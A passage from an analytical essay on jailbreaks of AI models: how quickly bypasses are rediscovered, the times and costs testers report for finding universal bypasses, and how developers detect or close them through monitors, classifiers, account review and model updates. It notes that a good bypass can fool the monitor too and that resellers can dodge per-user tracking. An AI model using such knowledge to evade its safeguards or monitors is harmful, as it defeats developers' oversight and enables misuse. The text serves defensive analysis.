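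It takes almost 12 years at the lower rate, and about three at the higher rate, before someone else is more likely than not to have found the same secret.

The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful. Herr and colleagues found that people rediscovered 13.9% of Android flaws within 60 days and 20% within 90, but only slightly more than 21% within 120. Rediscovery can come in a burst, perhaps because a new feature or tool leads many people to examine the same part of the software at once. The release of a new AI model probably has a similar effect, since many people try to break it in the first few days.

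Nobody has published a value of λ for bypasses. It should depend heavily on how many people could find the technique, because their individual rates add up. As an invented example, suppose each person looking for bypasses would find a particular technique about once in 100 years. With 1,000 people looking, λ is 10, and the chance of rediscovery within 30 days is 56%. If the technique needs rare expertise and only 20 people could find it, λ is 0.2 and the chance falls to 1.6%.

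Unlike most stockpiled exploits, a bypass of a hosted model may also stop working before anyone rediscovers it. If updates end a bypass at an average rate of μ times a year, the chance that someone else finds it first is λ ÷ (λ + μ). Suppose that bypasses last four months on average, so μ is 3. The chance of rediscovery is then 77% with 1,000 people looking and about 6% with 20. Most of the difficult bypasses would stop working before anyone else found them, while most of the easy ones would be found first.

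Measuring λ would also require deciding which bypasses are new, which is already a problem for bounties. Companies that run bounties could still estimate λ roughly from how many valid reports duplicate an earlier one and how long after it they arrive. This estimate would leave out people who never report anything, but it would be better than using a number from browsers.

### How long testers need to find a new bypass

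An attacker doesn't need to rediscover an unreported bypass if it is easy to find a different one that does the same job. The best evidence on this comes from the UK AI Security Institute. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, by December 2025 its testers had found a universal bypass in every system they had tested, but the time they needed varied a great deal. The table combines those results with later ones.

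| System | Forbidden subject | Time to find a universal bypass |
|---|---|---|
| A leading model from 2024–2025 | Biology | 10 minutes |
| Another leading model, released six months later | Biology | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, before its launch in July 2026 | Cyberattacks | Often within hours |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Cyberattacks | None found by the end of June |

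The tester got the ten-minute result by exploiting a publicly known weakness that the developer had left open. For the later model, the testers had to develop a new technique. That is a large improvement, but it applies to biology, which developers defend most heavily. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that a bypass took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content.

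The Decoder and The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) both reported the figure for GPT-5.5. The bypass worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI updated its safeguards in response, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI acknowledged that the institute had found universal cyber bypasses in every round of testing, and that these seemed to leave the model's hacking abilities intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one before launch. The institute expects further testing to find similar bypasses.

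An ordinary attacker would probably need longer than these times suggest. For GPT-5.6, the institute's testers could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, the reasoning of the system that checks for violations, and which classifier had flagged a request. They are also experts, and the institute expects a novice to take far longer. But attackers may be able to automate some of the work. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal bypasses against the best-defended systems.

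The cost of finding a bypass varies widely by model, according to FAR.AI's estimates. FAR.AI counted a bypass as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. It estimated that an attacker using its tools could spend $58 to find a universal bypass for Grok 4.5 that worked in every subject tested, or $24 to find one for cyberattacks alone. It put the cost for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose safeguards held, at more than $14,000. The institute's quick success against GPT-5.6 is consistent with this estimate, because FAR.AI's tools recombined known techniques without inside information.

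The most recent OpenAI results are more encouraging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private testing firms found no bypass that met the company's criteria, which required the model to comply and remain capable. But the card's section on safeguards gives no time-to-bypass figure from the institute, so the table can't be extended to GPT-6.

### How developers learn of bypasses without a report

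Anthropic says it wants itself and its safety partners to be the first to find major bypasses, before anyone can use them for harm. Developers have several ways to find bypasses that no one reports.

Anthropic keeps Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it can search past conversations for bypasses. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reported that the company does not train on this data, and that paid users of earlier models could opt out of data retention. The time limit protects privacy but restricts what the company can learn. If it first hears of a technique 45 days after someone began using it, it will have already deleted the first 15 days of conversations.

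Automated monitors can also flag a successful bypass while it is happening. OpenAI uses a fast classifier to pick out conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then judges whether an answer is too dangerous. In a deliberately difficult test set for GPT-5.6, the system caught 94.8% of the biological cases and 80.6% of the cyber cases.

A good bypass may fool the monitor as well as the model, and the developer then neither blocks the answer nor learns that anything went wrong. The developer may still notice the user's earlier failed attempts. OpenAI looks for repeated attempts and signs of escalation, and may respond by having staff review the account, restricting it or banning the user. Businesses that serve many people through one account can attach an identifier to each person's requests so that OpenAI can act against the right person, but a reseller of illicit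 access has no reason to do this.

Some unreported bypasses become known because people discuss them online. In the first months of ChatGPT, developers learned about bypasses from hobbyists' posts, and Cato's staff found Trim's tutorial by reading the forum. But developers don't seem to publish how many bypasses they find this way. Reading posts is also least useful against people like the Discord users who asked each other to keep quiet.

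The remaining option is to look for bypasses directly. OpenAI hired four private firms to test GPT-5.6 for more than a month before launch and blocked everything they found. It also ran automated searches that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a powerful AI chip. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks using the best bypass from these searches, almost the same as the 83.6% it completed without it. With blocking switched on, it completed 10% using the bypass, and none after further changes.

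That is a complete fix for one attack, but the institute's testers still found others in every round. A developer can close many bypasses this way without knowing how many remain. Contracted testers also can't fully replace outside finders, because they work for a limited time and usually know what the developer wants them to look for.

### Bypasses that stop working after an update

A developer can also close a bypass without learning of it. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested the model alone, without its classifiers, on prompts that other AI systems had written to defeat earlier GPT models. Astra refused 97.3% of the prompts about high-risk biology, compared with 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 91.5% of those about cyberattacks, compared with 59.0% for Sol.

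The comparison favors Astra because the prompts were designed to beat its predecessors. But half of them came from an attacking system that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, so the model had learned to resist more than the attacks it was trained on. Some bypasses that their finders had never disclosed probably stopped working on the same day.

More capable models aren't necessarily harder to bypass. The UK AI Security Institute found almost no relationship between models' scores on a hard science test and how often attacks on them succeeded. It concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them. If a developer makes little effort, an unreported bypass for its model may therefore survive several new versions.

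### Models whose weights are public

None of this helps much with open-weight models, because developers can't change the copies people already have. Attackers often don't need a bypass for these models, since they can cheaply remove the model's trained refusals with basic techniques, and whoever runs the model can switch off any separate classifiers. Davies reported that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

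Open-weight models also limit how long it is useful to keep a bypass in a closed model secret. In 2026 UK AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at cyber tasks as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays at four to seven months, and someone finds a way to unlock the hacking abilities of a closed model released in January but tells nobody, attackers could still get similar abilities from an open model between May and August.

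Developers can protect an open-weight model by removing dangerous material from its training data, which leaves less for a bypass to unlock. In October 2026 UK AISI reported that this worked well for models that deal with proteins and did little damage to their other abilities. But the protection did not necessarily last when someone fine-tuned their own copy of the model, that is, trained it further on new data.
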